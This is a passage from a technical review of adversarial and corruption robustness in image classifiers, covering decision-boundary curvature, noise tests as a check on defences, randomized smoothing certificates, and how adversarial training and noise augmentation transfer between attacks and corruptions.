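A straight edge in a slice is weak evidence that the boundary is flat. In the featured CIFAR-10 slice, typical noise has a length of 2.22. Over that distance, a boundary that curves with a radius of 80 would depart from a straight line by only 0.03, which is hard to see on such a plot. But if the boundary curves this way in all of its 3,071 directions, the formula will be wrong by about 0.03, more than a third of the predicted distance of 0.081.

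### Measured distances and curvature

Before Ford and colleagues compared attacks with noise, Fawzi and colleagues tested their own prediction about partly random attackers. For 1,000 pictures per network, they searched a random $m$-dimensional subspace of the $n$-dimensional input space for the smallest perturbation that changed the label. They divided its length by that of the smallest unrestricted perturbation, and then by the predicted ratio $\sqrt{n/m}$, so a result of 1 means that the prediction was exact. The table shows averages and standard deviations.

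| Network | $m/n = 1/4$ | $m/n = 1/16$ | $m/n = 1/100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.00 ± 0.06 | 1.01 ± 0.12 | 1.05 ± 0.34 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 1.01 ± 0.03 | 1.02 ± 0.07 | 1.10 ± 0.19 |
| VGG-F, ImageNet | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.02 ± 0.02 | 1.04 ± 0.06 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.02 ± 0.03 | 1.04 ± 0.08 |

The agreement is close, and chance in the choice of subspace explains much of the remaining spread. For CIFAR-10, 1% of the dimensions is about 31, and a perfectly flat boundary between two classes would give 1.02 ± 0.13. An attacker with 31 random directions can still choose the best combination of them, whereas random noise has only one direction. The table therefore shows that the prediction holds over most of the range from worst-case attacks to random noise, but it does not cover random noise itself.

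Fawzi and colleagues also drew decision boundaries in planes spanned by the smallest perturbation and a random direction. The boundaries were nearly straight except where several classes met. The researchers presented these drawings as support for low curvature, which they considered too difficult to measure in so many dimensions.

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) made that measurement in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, using residual networks trained on CIFAR-10 and 100 test pictures that the networks classified correctly. They first found the shortest perturbation that reaches the boundary, then the shortest one at right angles to it, and so on for 50 directions. They also sampled 100 random directions within the space that these perturbations span. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly as they added directions. This counts against the ideas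 that adversarial examples are isolated points and that errors near real pictures mostly form tiny pockets that noise would never hit. They could measure the distance only where the boundary lay within the range of valid pixel values, as it did for at least 40% of sampled directions in the ordinary network and 60% in the adversarially trained one.

Their curvature measurements give less support to the half-space model. At every boundary point they examined, the boundary bent towards the picture in some directions and away from it in others. It was much more curved in the directions that attacks use than in random ones, which helps explain why it looked so straight in the planes that Fawzi and colleagues examined.

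These bends can partly cancel. To a first approximation, the error rate in noise depends on the curvature averaged over all directions, so a boundary can bend strongly and still produce about as many errors as a flat one. In the ordinary networks the average tended to be negative, meaning that on balance the boundary bent away from the picture. The formula then overstates the distance to the nearest error. Paiton and colleagues measured curvature only at boundary points near the picture, whereas noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ crosses the boundary about 5.5 away. They also did not compare their measurements with error rates in noise.

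They also found that adversarial training makes the boundary flatter, which seems to conflict with the earlier plot, where the adversarially trained network fitted the flat-boundary line worst. The picture may have several flat boundaries around it instead of one. Suppose all nine wrong classes in CIFAR-10 have a flat boundary at the same distance, in unrelated directions. An error rate of 1% then leaves about 0.11% for each class, which puts each boundary 3.06$\sigma$ away instead of 2.33$\sigma$. The errors would be nearly a third further away than the formula predicts, and Ford and colleagues saw a deviation in the same direction. Paiton and colleagues' results give this explanation some support, since adversarial training increased the variety of wrong classes near the picture for eight of the ten classes. But neither group tested it directly, and PGD's failure to find the closest errors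 would have a similar effect.

### How strong the noise has to be

Networks often pass noise tests but fail under attack, which may seem odd if errors in noise and adversarial examples are closely related. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, measured how often this happens. For each picture that they could attack successfully, they drew 2,000 random perturbations of up to ten times the attack's length. On ImageNet, attacks succeeded on 94.2% of the pictures that a ResNet-50 had classified correctly, but at least one random perturbation caused an error on only 2.5% of the successfully attacked pictures. For VGG-19, the figures were 97.07% and 1.4%. The researchers conclude that random noise is an inefficient way to detect adversarial examples.

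Gilmer, one of Ford's co-authors, uses noise to reach what looks like the opposite conclusion in his slides *The Robustness Problem*. In his example, a 1% error rate on random perturbations of length 79 implies an adversarial example at length 0.5. He argues that an adversarial example is simply "the nearest error" and that any network that makes errors has a nearest one, so research should concentrate on errors under changed conditions.

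The two positions are compatible because the noise differs greatly in strength. Gilmer's noise is 158 times longer than the attack. Sutton and colleagues use noise at most ten times longer, and at that length a flat boundary on ImageNet pictures is about 39 standard deviations away, so random noise would essentially never cross it. They also hold the length of the noise fixed in their theorems as the number of dimensions grows, which is why the chance of an error shrinks exponentially. It would not shrink with a fixed $\sigma$ per pixel, as in the half-space formula.

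Sutton and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results are more surprising. They split the dataset into two-class problems, such as aeroplane against cat, and trained a small network on each. In the typical problem, random perturbations ten times as long as the attack caused at least one error for 40.57% of the attackable test pictures, compared with 2.57% at five times and 0.17% at twice. With a flat boundary at the attack's distance, perturbations at ten times would cause an error about once in 70 million draws, so 2,000 draws should almost never have found one. However, they searched only along the gradient at the clean picture, a weak attack that tends to overestimate the distance to the nearest error. If that distance were 0.6 times the attack's length, a flat boundary would produce an error in about half of tests with 2,000 draws. A boundary that curves towards the picture would also produce more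 errors, and their experiment cannot separate the two causes.

### The MNIST exception

The relationship did not hold for one network in the study by Ford and colleagues. This network, which Mądry and colleagues had adversarially trained on MNIST, resisted small l-infinity perturbations but did worse than an ordinary network in most kinds of noise.

| Test | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
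|---|---|---|
| Clean pictures | 99.2% | 98.4% |
| Pepper noise (random pixels turned black) | 81.4% | 27.5% |
| Gaussian noise, $\sigma = 0.3$ | 96.9% | 78.2% |
| Gaussian noise restricted to the 100 main directions of variation in the data | 63.3% | 47.1% |
| Random warping | 89.5% | 93.2% |

The likely reason is that the network learned to threshold its input. Most MNIST pixels are almost black or almost white, so a network can treat everything below some level as black and everything above it as white. If that level is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, an attacker who may change each pixel by at most 0.3 can raise a black pixel only to 0.3 or lower a white one only to 0.7, and neither change affects the thresholded image.

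Random noise has no such cap on how much it changes each pixel. Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 0.3$ pushes a black pixel past 0.5 about 5% of the time, so thresholding flips roughly 37 of the 784 pixels in a typical noisy copy. Pepper noise can turn a white pixel fully black, and thresholding doesn't remove it.

Thresholding also breaks the flat-boundary assumption. The set of pictures that produce the same thresholded picture is a box, with one flat face for each pixel. Every change within the attacker's budget stays inside the box, while noise almost always pushes the picture out through dozens of faces at once. Outside the box, the prediction depends on how the rest of the network handles flipped pixels, which can't be inferred from a single plane. Thresholding works poorly on photographs, whose pixels take many intermediate values, so MNIST is an unusual case. It still proves that a network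 can gain real robustness to one attack budget while becoming less robust to noise.

### Noise as a check on defences

Ford and colleagues suggest testing defences in Gaussian noise partly because measuring accuracy in noise is easier than computing the exact distance to the nearest error. Computing that distance is an NP-hard problem, meaning that no known method solves it efficiently in general. The noise test also does not rely on gradients.

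The masked defences that gained nothing in noise were ImageNet defences that reduced the number of brightness levels, compressed the picture as a JPEG, moved pixels around, smoothed or denoised the picture, or resized and padded it at random. Plain Gaussian augmentation did improve accuracy in noise. If boundaries are nearly flat, a defence that actually pushes errors further from the image must also reduce errors in noise, so the lack of any gain should have been a warning that these defences had not done so.

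A defence can fail this check and still be useful. The MNIST network would have failed it, although it did resist small l-infinity changes. A failure is a good reason to run stronger attacks, particularly ones that don't use gradients.

Passing the noise test proves less than failing it. A pass shows that the defence has reduced the number of errors in noise, which gradient masking alone does not do. Judging by the curvature measurements, the nearest remaining error could still be much closer than the formula predicts. A developer could also combine Gaussian augmentation with a layer that hides the gradients. That network would make fewer errors in noise and might also withstand PGD, but an attack that worked around the hidden gradients could still find errors close to most images.

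## How randomized smoothing turns accuracy in noise into a guarantee

Accuracy in Gaussian noise provably gives robustness to worst-case perturbations in one setting, randomized smoothing, which takes a majority vote of a network's predictions on noisy copies of a picture. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that an attacker must perturb the picture by at least a known distance to change the result of this vote, whatever the shape of the network's decision boundaries.

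Let $f$ be the network and $g$ the voting classifier, also called the smoothed classifier:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; \mathbb{P}\left[f(x+\varepsilon) = c\right], \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

Suppose $f$ gives the winning label to a share $p_A$ of all possible noisy copies and the runner-up to a share $p_B$. Then $g$ returns the same label for every picture within an l2 distance of

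$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

Suppose $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.99$, and the other 1% of copies all get the same wrong label. The two values of $\Phi^{-1}$ are 2.33 and $-2.33$, so the radius is 1.16, more than twice the usual l2 budget on CIFAR-10. If no single wrong label gets more than 0.2% of the copies, the radius rises to 1.30.

### Why the vote is stable

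The explanation in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) is that the noisy copies of two nearby pictures overlap heavily, so the network's average answers on them cannot differ much. The proof finds the largest possible difference. With two classes it goes as follows:

1. An attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$, which moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by $\delta$.
2. Many different networks could have the same share $p_A$ at the original picture. The proof looks for the one whose share falls most when the cloud moves.
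3. After the move, the noisy pictures that have become relatively more likely are those furthest along $\delta$. The worst network therefore has all its errors there, behind a flat boundary perpendicular to $\delta$.
4. For this network, the winning share after the move is $\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \|\delta\|/\sigma\right)$.
5. The winning label keeps its majority as long as this share exceeds one half, which means $\|\delta\| < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$.

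In the example, a perturbation of length 1.0 could at worst reduce the winning share from 99% to 63%, and one of length 1.16 could reduce it to 50%.

The isoperimetric inequality also gives 1.16, as an upper limit on the median distance from noisy pictures to the network's nearest error. That distance is largest when the errors form a half-space. A half-space is the worst case for the vote, but even then no perturbation shorter than 1.16 changes the result. The two results differ because the inequality concerns the distance to a single error, while the vote changes only when errors fill about half of the noise cloud around the perturbed picture. If $f$ is itself a linear classifier with two classes, voting changes nothing and $R$ is exactly the distance to its boundary.

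### Estimating the vote

Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling:

1. Label 100 noisy copies and take the most common label as the candidate.
2. Label 100,000 fresh copies and count how many get the candidate label.
3. From that count, compute a lower bound on $p_A$ that holds with 99.9% confidence.
4. Use one minus this bound as the upper bound on $p_B$.
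5. If the bound on $p_A$ exceeds one half, return the label and the radius $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$, using the bound in place of $p_A$. Otherwise abstain.

If 99,000 of the 100,000 copies get the candidate label, the lower bound is about 98.9%, and the certified radius is 1.145 instead of 1.16.

The number of samples also limits the radius. If the network gives all 100,000 copies the same label, the procedure cannot certify a true share above 0.99993, because a share that low would still produce this result once in a thousand attempts. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.99993)$ is about 3.8, the largest radius is 3.8$\sigma$, which is 0.95 at $\sigma = 0.25$ and 1.9 at $\sigma = 0.5$. Extra samples raise this limit slowly. A million copies would bring it to 4.35$\sigma$, and 5$\sigma$ would take about 24 million.

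### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee applies to the voting classifier, but the network inside it still makes the same errors on nearby images. For the hypothetical network whose only errors fill a tiny ball 0.04 away from the picture, the vote would be unanimous and get the largest radius that the sampling allows. Without the vote, the network would still misclassify images in that ball. *Theoretical evidence for adversarial robustness through randomization* (Pinot, Meunier and colleagues, 2019) draws a related distinction between a network that injects noise when it runs and the new classifier that smoothing builds from it.

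The vote's label can stay the same throughout the certified radius and still be wrong, so researchers report certified accuracy at a radius $r$, which is the share of test pictures that the vote labels correctly with a certified radius of at least $r$. Users normally run the vote with far fewer noisy copies than certification requires, so an attacker who stays within the radius can still push the winning share close to one half and make the classifier abstain.

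Two networks with the same average accuracy in noise can differ in certified accuracy. Suppose both label 60% of noisy copies correctly at $\sigma = 0.5$. The first is right on 60% of the copies of every picture, so its majority vote labels every picture correctly, but no certified radius exceeds 0.13 if the remaining copies of each picture share one wrong label. The second is right on 99.9% of the copies for about 60% of the pictures and almost never right on the rest. Its majority vote is correct on only about 60% of pictures, but those are certified to a radius of 1.55.

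### Making the network better in noise

For any single picture, though, more accuracy in noise always means a larger radius. At $\sigma = 0.5$, raising $p_A$ from 90% to 99% raises the radius from 0.64 to 1.16. An ordinary network does poorly in heavy noise because it wasn't trained on heavily noisy pictures. Cohen and colleagues therefore added Gaussian noise to the training pictures, with the same $\sigma$ as in the vote.

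Certified accuracy falls sharply if the network has not trained on noise. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) compares methods on CIFAR-10 using l1 budgets, which limit the sum of all the changes to a picture. At an l1 radius of 0.5, one method that votes over Laplace noise certified 55.7% of pictures when the network had trained on noise and 10.6% when it had not. Guessing among ten classes would be right about 10% of the time.

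Another approach, introduced by *Denoised Smoothing* (2020), removes the noise before classifying by placing a trained denoiser in front of a fixed classifier. The theorem still applies, because the denoiser and classifier together count as $f$. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced the custom denoiser with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove Gaussian noise of many strengths and normally used to generate images. They found the diffusion step whose noise level matches $\sigma$, ran the model once at that step on each noisy copy, and passed the result to a standard classifier.

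They used no adversarial training, so the certified robustness came entirely from accuracy in noise. On ImageNet they certified 71.1% of images at a radius of 0.5, against 57% for the best earlier method, but only 13.1% at a radius of 3.0, about ten points below the best earlier result. They attribute the weaker result to the denoiser, which under very heavy noise adds content that was not in the original image and can belong to the wrong class. Running the usual random, many-step diffusion process made this worse, although a deterministic many-step version beat the single pass in their tests on CIFAR-10.

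Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the classifier instead in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*. They adjusted the noise by gradient steps until the denoised picture confused the classifier, then trained the classifier on those pictures. The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet by l2 radius, with the same classifier's clean accuracy in brackets.

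| Method | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, noise training | 49% (67%) | 37% (57%) | 19% (57%) | 12% (44%) |
| Carlini and colleagues, denoiser and standard classifier | 71.1% (82.8%) | 54.3% (77.1%) | 29.5% (60.0%) | 13.1% (60.0%) |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, classifier tuned on hard noise | 74% (79%) | 64% (79%) | 40% (68%) | 29% (68%) |

The last row has the highest figures, but Hedayatnia and colleagues certified only 100 ImageNet images, so the 74% could easily be off by eight or nine points. Carlini and colleagues certified 1,000. The gain is more convincing at large radii. On CIFAR-10, Hedayatnia and colleagues also improved on ordinary fine-tuning on denoised images, from 42.8% to 46.6% at a radius of 1.0.

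Each row also combines classifiers with different values of $\sigma$. Carlini and colleagues reach 82.8% clean accuracy with $\sigma = 0.25$, but they can't certify any picture at a radius of 1.0 with that classifier. They drew 10,000 copies, which can certify a radius of at most 3.2$\sigma$, or 0.8 in this case. With $\sigma = 1.0$ they can certify a radius of 3.0, but certified accuracy at 0.5 falls to 50%. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) addresses this tradeoff by choosing $\sigma$ separately for each picture. The chosen value must stay the same throughout the certified region, because the theorem assumes it does and an attacker might otherwise target the choice.

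The main alternative to smoothing, which needs no vote, limits how fast a network's output can change as its input changes, then divides the winning margin by that limit to get a radius. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled this approach to networks with one to two billion weights. They certified 22.4% of ImageNet pictures at a radius of 1.0, with 41.0% clean accuracy. These results are well below those from smoothing, but the guarantee is certain, whereas each smoothing certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong.

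### Costs and limits

Heavier noise allows larger certified radii but destroys information in the image. The ImageNet classifier that Carlini and colleagues used scores 88.6% without any defence. With smoothing, its clean accuracy is 82.8% at $\sigma = 0.25$, 77.1% at 0.5 and 60.0% at 1.0.

The vote is also slow. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet picture with a ResNet-50. Getting a label without a radius took only 0.15 seconds with 100 copies at $\sigma = 0.25$ and reached 65% accuracy, but the classifier abstained on 12% of pictures. Denoising adds a much larger network to every pass. Carlini and colleagues report 1.5 seconds per image at a batch size of 32. If that is the time for a whole batch, 10,000 copies take about eight minutes, and if it is the time for each copy, they take over four hours. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*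 reports certification nearly ten times faster than standard smoothing by calculating how noise passes through a locally linear approximation of the network.

For l-infinity budgets the guarantee is weak. Cohen and colleagues also proved that, if only the class shares are known, the certified region is exactly an l2 ball, because for any longer perturbation some network with the same shares would change its vote. An l-infinity budget of $\epsilon$ allows l2 lengths up to $\epsilon\sqrt{n}$, so a radius $R$ covers only an l-infinity budget of $R/\sqrt{n}$. For an ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a radius of 1.0 covers a change of about two-thirds of one brightness level per color value. Even the radius of 3.0, at which Hedayatnia and colleagues certified 29%, covers just under 2/255, half the usual budget. Covering the full 4/255 would take a radius of 6.1, which requires $\sigma$ of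 at least 1.6 with 100,000 copies, and clean accuracy is already poor at $\sigma = 1.0$.

Natural degradation usually lies far outside the certified radius. Brightening an ImageNet picture by adding 0.1 to every number is a change of length 38.8, and covering 5% of a mid-grey picture with a black square is a change of length about 43. The voting classifier may still label such pictures correctly, but the theorem does not guarantee it. The same is true of blur and fog.

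A guarantee against other changes requires a vote over inputs randomized in a suitable way. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) sets out the general principle and applies it to attackers who alter labels in the training data. For any kind of random change, a bound on how far the attack can shift the distribution of randomized inputs also limits how much the vote can change. Voting over copies with parts masked out, for instance, can protect against adversarial patches. Each guarantee holds only for the changes its proof covers, so accuracy in Gaussian noise cannot guarantee robustness to fog or occlusion.

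## Training for one kind of robustness and testing for the other

Training for one kind of robustness could improve the other, even if nothing guarantees it. Researchers have tested this by keeping the architecture and training pictures fixed, changing only the perturbations the network trains on, and measuring accuracy both on degraded pictures and under attack. Training on worst-case perturbations improves accuracy on pictures with noise or some kinds of blur but lowers it on pictures with fog or low contrast. Training on degraded pictures gives little or no protection against attacks.

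### From worst-case training to corruptions

Ford and colleagues compared four CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture. One was trained normally, and one was the network that Mądry and colleagues had trained against l-infinity attacks of size 8/255. The other two were trained on images with added Gaussian noise, at a level drawn at random for each image between zero and an upper limit of 0.1 or 0.4. On CIFAR-10-C, the normally trained network had an average accuracy of 76.3% and the adversarially trained one 80.9%. The noise-trained networks averaged 81.2% with the lower limit and 74.7% with the higher one. These averages exclude Gaussian noise, which two of the networks had trained on.

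Judged by the averages, adversarial training and light noise training look like equally good general remedies. The breakdown by corruption is much less uniform:

| Corruption | Ordinary | Adversarial training | Gaussian augmentation up to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise (three kinds) | 58.5% | 77.8% | 88.1% |
| Glass blur | 51.1% | 80.2% | 79.6% |
| Other blurs (four kinds) | 80.5% | 82.2% | 75.8% |
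| Pixelation and JPEG | 75.6% | 85.4% | 89.5% |
| Snow, brightness and elastic stretching | 87.4% | 83.8% | 87.1% |
| Fog | 90.4% | 72.7% | 71.5% |
| Contrast | 92.2% | 77.0% | 58.9% |

Adversarial training raised accuracy on eight of the fifteen corruptions and lowered it on seven. The three noises and glass blur account for three quarters of the points gained. Accuracy rose by 6.8 points on Gaussian blur and 2.9 on zoom blur, but fell slightly on defocus and motion blur. A benchmark with more weather corruptions and fewer noises would have led to the opposite conclusion about the same networks.

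The accuracy losses on fog and contrast grow with severity. At the mildest contrast setting, the adversarially trained network scored 86.7% against 94.7% for the ordinary one, and much of that gap probably comes from its lower accuracy on clean pictures. At the most severe setting, it scored 55.3% against 85.7%, and the network with light noise training scored 19.4%. Fog and low contrast change a picture smoothly over large areas, whereas noise changes each pixel separately, which may explain why the results differ between them.

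Gaussian augmentation gave the same pattern on ImageNet. Training with noise levels up to 0.4 raised accuracy on the three noises from 39.0% to 67.1%, but lowered it on fog from 60.0% to 54.0% and on contrast from 45.2% to 39.0%. Those figures are for corruptions added in memory. On the published files, which also have JPEG compression, the gain on noise was about 4 points instead of 28. Slight compression removed most of the benefit, so the training had taught the network to handle one rather specific kind of noise.

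### How the training budget changes the result

Other experiments seemed to contradict the gain from adversarial training. In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) tested a published adversarially trained ImageNet network. It did slightly worse than an ordinary network on elastic stretching and JPEG compression, and much worse on other corruptions.

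Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, suspected that the results depended on the perturbation budget. Earlier comparisons had used published networks whose developers chose the budget to resist attacks, not corruptions. Kireev and colleagues trained the same small residual network on CIFAR-10 with different budgets. Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C was 74.5% without adversarial training, 82.7% with an l-infinity budget of 1/255, and 73.8% with the usual 8/255.

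Their results for l2 budgets, broken down by corruption, show what happens as the budget grows:

| l2 budget in training | Average of 15 corruptions | Gaussian noise | Glass blur | Fog | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary) | 74.6% | 47.1% | 56.6% | 88.5% | 76.4% |
| 0.01 | 78.2% | 59.6% | 62.7% | 86.7% | 72.3% |
| 0.1 | 83.4% | 83.4% | 77.2% | 77.5% | 63.5% |
| 0.2 | 82.9% | 85.1% | 81.6% | 71.5% | 59.3% |
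| 0.5 | 79.4% | 83.8% | 81.5% | 61.5% | 50.5% |
| 1.0 | 73.7% | 78.4% | 76.7% | 54.1% | 44.0% |

The average peaks at a budget of 0.1, a fifth of what CIFAR-10 attacks commonly use, so the network that best resists attacks of length 0.5 is not the best one for corruptions. The best budget also varies by corruption. It is 0.5 for impulse noise and 0.05 to 0.08 for frost. Results on fog and contrast get worse at every budget tested, so excessive budgets alone don't explain the tradeoff on those two.

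The gain on noise is consistent with the half-space model. Noise at the highest severity on CIFAR-10-C has an average length of 5.34, more than fifty times the best training budget of 0.1, but its component towards a flat boundary is typically only about 0.1. Moving the boundary back by 0.1 should therefore considerably reduce errors on such noise. Under the model, there is no similar reason to expect a gain on fog, and accuracy on fog did not improve.

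Kireev and colleagues chose each budget by its score on the corruption benchmark, which slightly inflates the best result. The scores in the table rise and fall smoothly, so luck is unlikely to explain much of the gain. Kireev and colleagues can't fully explain why their result differs from that of Ford and colleagues, whose network did gain on average at 8/255. They point to differences in architecture and training settings, and the two averages also cover slightly different sets of corruptions.

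The gain nearly disappears on larger images. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the best l2 budget, 0.05, raised accuracy on corrupted images from 47.5% to 48.4%. The l-infinity version reached 47.7%. A second training run could change differences this small.

AdvProp, a variant of adversarial training, avoids almost all of the loss on fog. It trains on clean and attacked pictures together but keeps separate normalization statistics (the running averages that a network uses to rescale its internal signals) for each kind, and uses only the statistics from clean pictures at test time. It averaged 82.9% on CIFAR-10-C, close to ordinary adversarial training. It scored 88.2% on fog, against 88.5% for the undefended network, but still lost almost eight points on contrast.

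Kireev and colleagues also replaced the pixel budget with one that tracks human judgments of similarity more closely. The distance they started from, called LPIPS, compares the internal signals that two pictures produce in a network. Training against the worst change within an LPIPS budget is slow, so they relaxed the problem:

1. Pass the picture through the network and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the signals at several chosen layers, including the input.
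2. At each of those layers, add a perturbation along the gradient, with its own l2 budget.
3. Train the network to give the right label despite all the perturbations at once.

Relaxed worst-case training reached 84.1% on CIFAR-10-C. Adding it to AugMix, a method that mixes several randomly transformed copies of each training picture, raised the score from 86.9% to 88.5%. On the ImageNet subset, the combination raised the score from AugMix's 52.3% to 54.8%. So worst-case training gives some corruption robustness that augmentation doesn't provide.

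### Noise training and its own noise level

In the comparison by Kireev and colleagues, noise training averaged 80.5% accuracy across the corruptions at its best noise level, about three points below l2 adversarial training. This is odd if noise errors and adversarial examples are so closely related.

Part of the answer is how far the noisy copies are from the original picture. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 puts almost every copy of a CIFAR-10 picture about 2.77 away from the original. Training on these copies lowers the average loss at that distance, but it doesn't penalize errors closer to the picture. Adversarial training instead looks for the worst point at any distance up to its budget.

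Kireev and colleagues tested this by adding noise of many strengths to 1,000 test pictures. The network trained with noise of 0.05 on every picture had its lowest loss just below that level. Its loss was higher in stronger noise, as expected, but also in weaker noise and on clean pictures. They call this σ-overfitting, meaning that the network has adapted to one amount of noise as well as to one kind. The adversarially trained network's loss had no such dip.

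Adding noise to only half the pictures in each training batch reduced the problem but did not remove it. It raised accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 80.5% to 85.0%, with the best noise level moving from 0.05 to 0.1, and clean accuracy from 92.5% to 93.2%. On the ImageNet subset, noise on every picture gave 46.7%, below the ordinary network's 47.5%, while noise on half of them gave 55.2%. The network's loss still had a bump at a noise level of 0.2, where it was about 1.6 times its value at 0.45.

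With the remedy, noise training overtakes adversarial training on CIFAR-10-C, 85.0% to 83.4%. Nearly all of the lead comes from the three noise corruptions, which closely resemble the noise used in training. On the other twelve corruptions, the two methods average 83.9% and 83.8%, compared with 80.1% for the ordinary network. Both methods therefore transfer about equally well to damage that isn't noise, but both lose roughly ten points or more on fog and contrast.

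Random perturbations of other shapes help too. Siedel, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random p-norm Corruptions*, trained on random perturbations measured in several p-norms, a family that includes l2 and l-infinity. The combination significantly improved robustness to corruptions. The method does not search for the worst perturbation, so corruption robustness can improve without adversarial training.

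### From corruption training to attacks

Laugros and colleagues ran the clearest experiment in the opposite direction. They built a data set from ImageNet with 10,000 pictures in each of five broad classes (bird, dog, insect, primate and fish), which made dozens of training runs practical. Their main network was a ResNet-18 that labelled 83% of clean pictures correctly, and they report that a larger ResNet-50 gave the same conclusions.

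They began with seventeen kinds of degradation and dropped JPEG compression and coarser brightness levels, because these barely lowered the ordinary network's accuracy. After merging the noises and the blurs, they had ten: Gaussian noise, periodic interference patterns, occlusion by square masks, defocus blur, contrast loss, brightness changes, colour changes, translation, rotation and vertical flipping. For each, they computed a robustness score by dividing accuracy on the degraded pictures by accuracy on clean ones.

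One network trained on all ten degradations. Its mean score rose from 0.85 to 0.97, and it gained on every one of them. To check that this was more than memorizing the test, they trained further networks on nine degradations and tested each on the one it had not seen. Each was slightly more robust to the unseen degradation than the ordinary network. Then they attacked the fully trained network:

| Network | FGSM, white-box | PGD, white-box | FGSM made on another network | PGD made on another network |
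|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Trained on all ten degradations | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Trained on PGD examples | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Training on a broad set of degradations made no useful difference to robustness against any of the attacks. Conversely, four networks trained on different attacks had mean scores of 0.84 or 0.85 on the ten degradations, the same as the ordinary network. Laugros and colleagues concluded that the two kinds of robustness are "independent attributes".

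For the adversarially trained networks, that conclusion doesn't follow from the data. The means are equal because large changes in the individual scores cancel out. In the network trained on PGD examples, the score rose from 0.81 to 0.95 on Gaussian noise, from 0.78 to 0.94 on blur and from 0.81 to 0.88 on interference patterns. It fell from 0.87 to 0.75 on contrast, from 0.94 to 0.87 on brightness and from 0.89 to 0.81 on translation. On occlusion it hardly moved, from 0.95 to 0.94. If the two properties were independent, training for one should leave each score for the other roughly unchanged. The gains and losses match those that Ford and colleagues found with another architecture and data set. The mean also depends on which ten degradations are included, and using two blurs instead of one would have produced a positive link. Each score is also divided by clean accuracy, which adversarial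 training usually lowers. Laugros and colleagues report clean accuracy only for the ordinary network, so actual accuracy on degraded pictures may have fallen even where the score stayed level.

The finding that corruption training gives no protection against attacks is stronger. FGSM and PGD are weak by current standards, and PGD was run here without random restarts, but that would be a serious objection only if the network had withstood the attacks. The small number of networks matters more, since testing two architectures and one recipe for corruption training can't rule out that another recipe would work.

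A second reservation is that the attacks may have been too large to reveal a small gain in robustness. Laugros and colleagues drew the budget for each picture at random, from about 1/255 to 13/255, with an average near 7/255. On a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, 7/255 allows a change with an l2 length of more than 10. Under the half-space model, even a network with excellent accuracy in noise would fail completely at that budget. The scores of 0.00 and 0.01 are therefore compatible with the geometric argument, but they leave open whether training on degradations moved the nearest errors farther away, though not far enough to withstand these attacks. Attacks on another network are some evidence that it didn't, because the scores there lie well between zero and one and still show no gain.

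### Augmentation methods under attack

Ford and colleagues found that networks trained with Gaussian noise resisted PGD with 100 steps moderately better than ordinary networks, though less well than the adversarially trained one. The gain is probably modest because networks trained this way still make many errors on new noisy pictures. A CIFAR-10 network trained with noise of standard deviation 0.15 reached 99.9% accuracy on its noisy training pictures but only 77.5% on noisy test pictures. If a picture had that average error rate of 22.5% and the decision boundary near it were flat, the boundary would be only 0.11 away.

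Rusak and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with noise on half of the pictures and tuned the noise level carefully. That was enough to beat almost all earlier methods on ImageNet-C. They then made the noise itself adversarial. A small second network learns to turn random numbers into noise that maximally confuses the classifier, and the classifier trains against it:

1. The generator produces noise independently for each pixel, and a scaling step gives every sample the same l2 length.
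2. The generator's weights change so that its noise raises the classifier's loss.
3. The classifier trains on a mixture of 50% clean pictures, 30% pictures with the current noise and 20% with noise from earlier versions of the generator.
4. At intervals a new generator starts from scratch, so that the search for damaging noise doesn't get stuck in a local minimum, where no small change to the generator improves it.

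This method searches for the worst distribution of noise and applies random draws from it to every picture. An ordinary attacker is far stronger because it chooses the worst perturbation for each picture separately. The generator cannot align its noise with $w$, the direction of the nearest boundary in the geometric argument, because $w$ differs from picture to picture and the noise does not depend on the picture. A variant that lets neighbouring pixels vary together helped on snow.

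This training gave the ResNet-50 its best score to that point on ImageNet-C, including on corruptions other than noise. Rusak and colleagues report only that their noise-trained network was "slightly" more accurate than an ordinary one against attacks on clean ImageNet pictures. They conclude that robustness to attacks does not imply robustness to corruptions, but that the reverse may hold to some degree. The half-space model predicts a slight improvement like this one, which is of little use as a defence.

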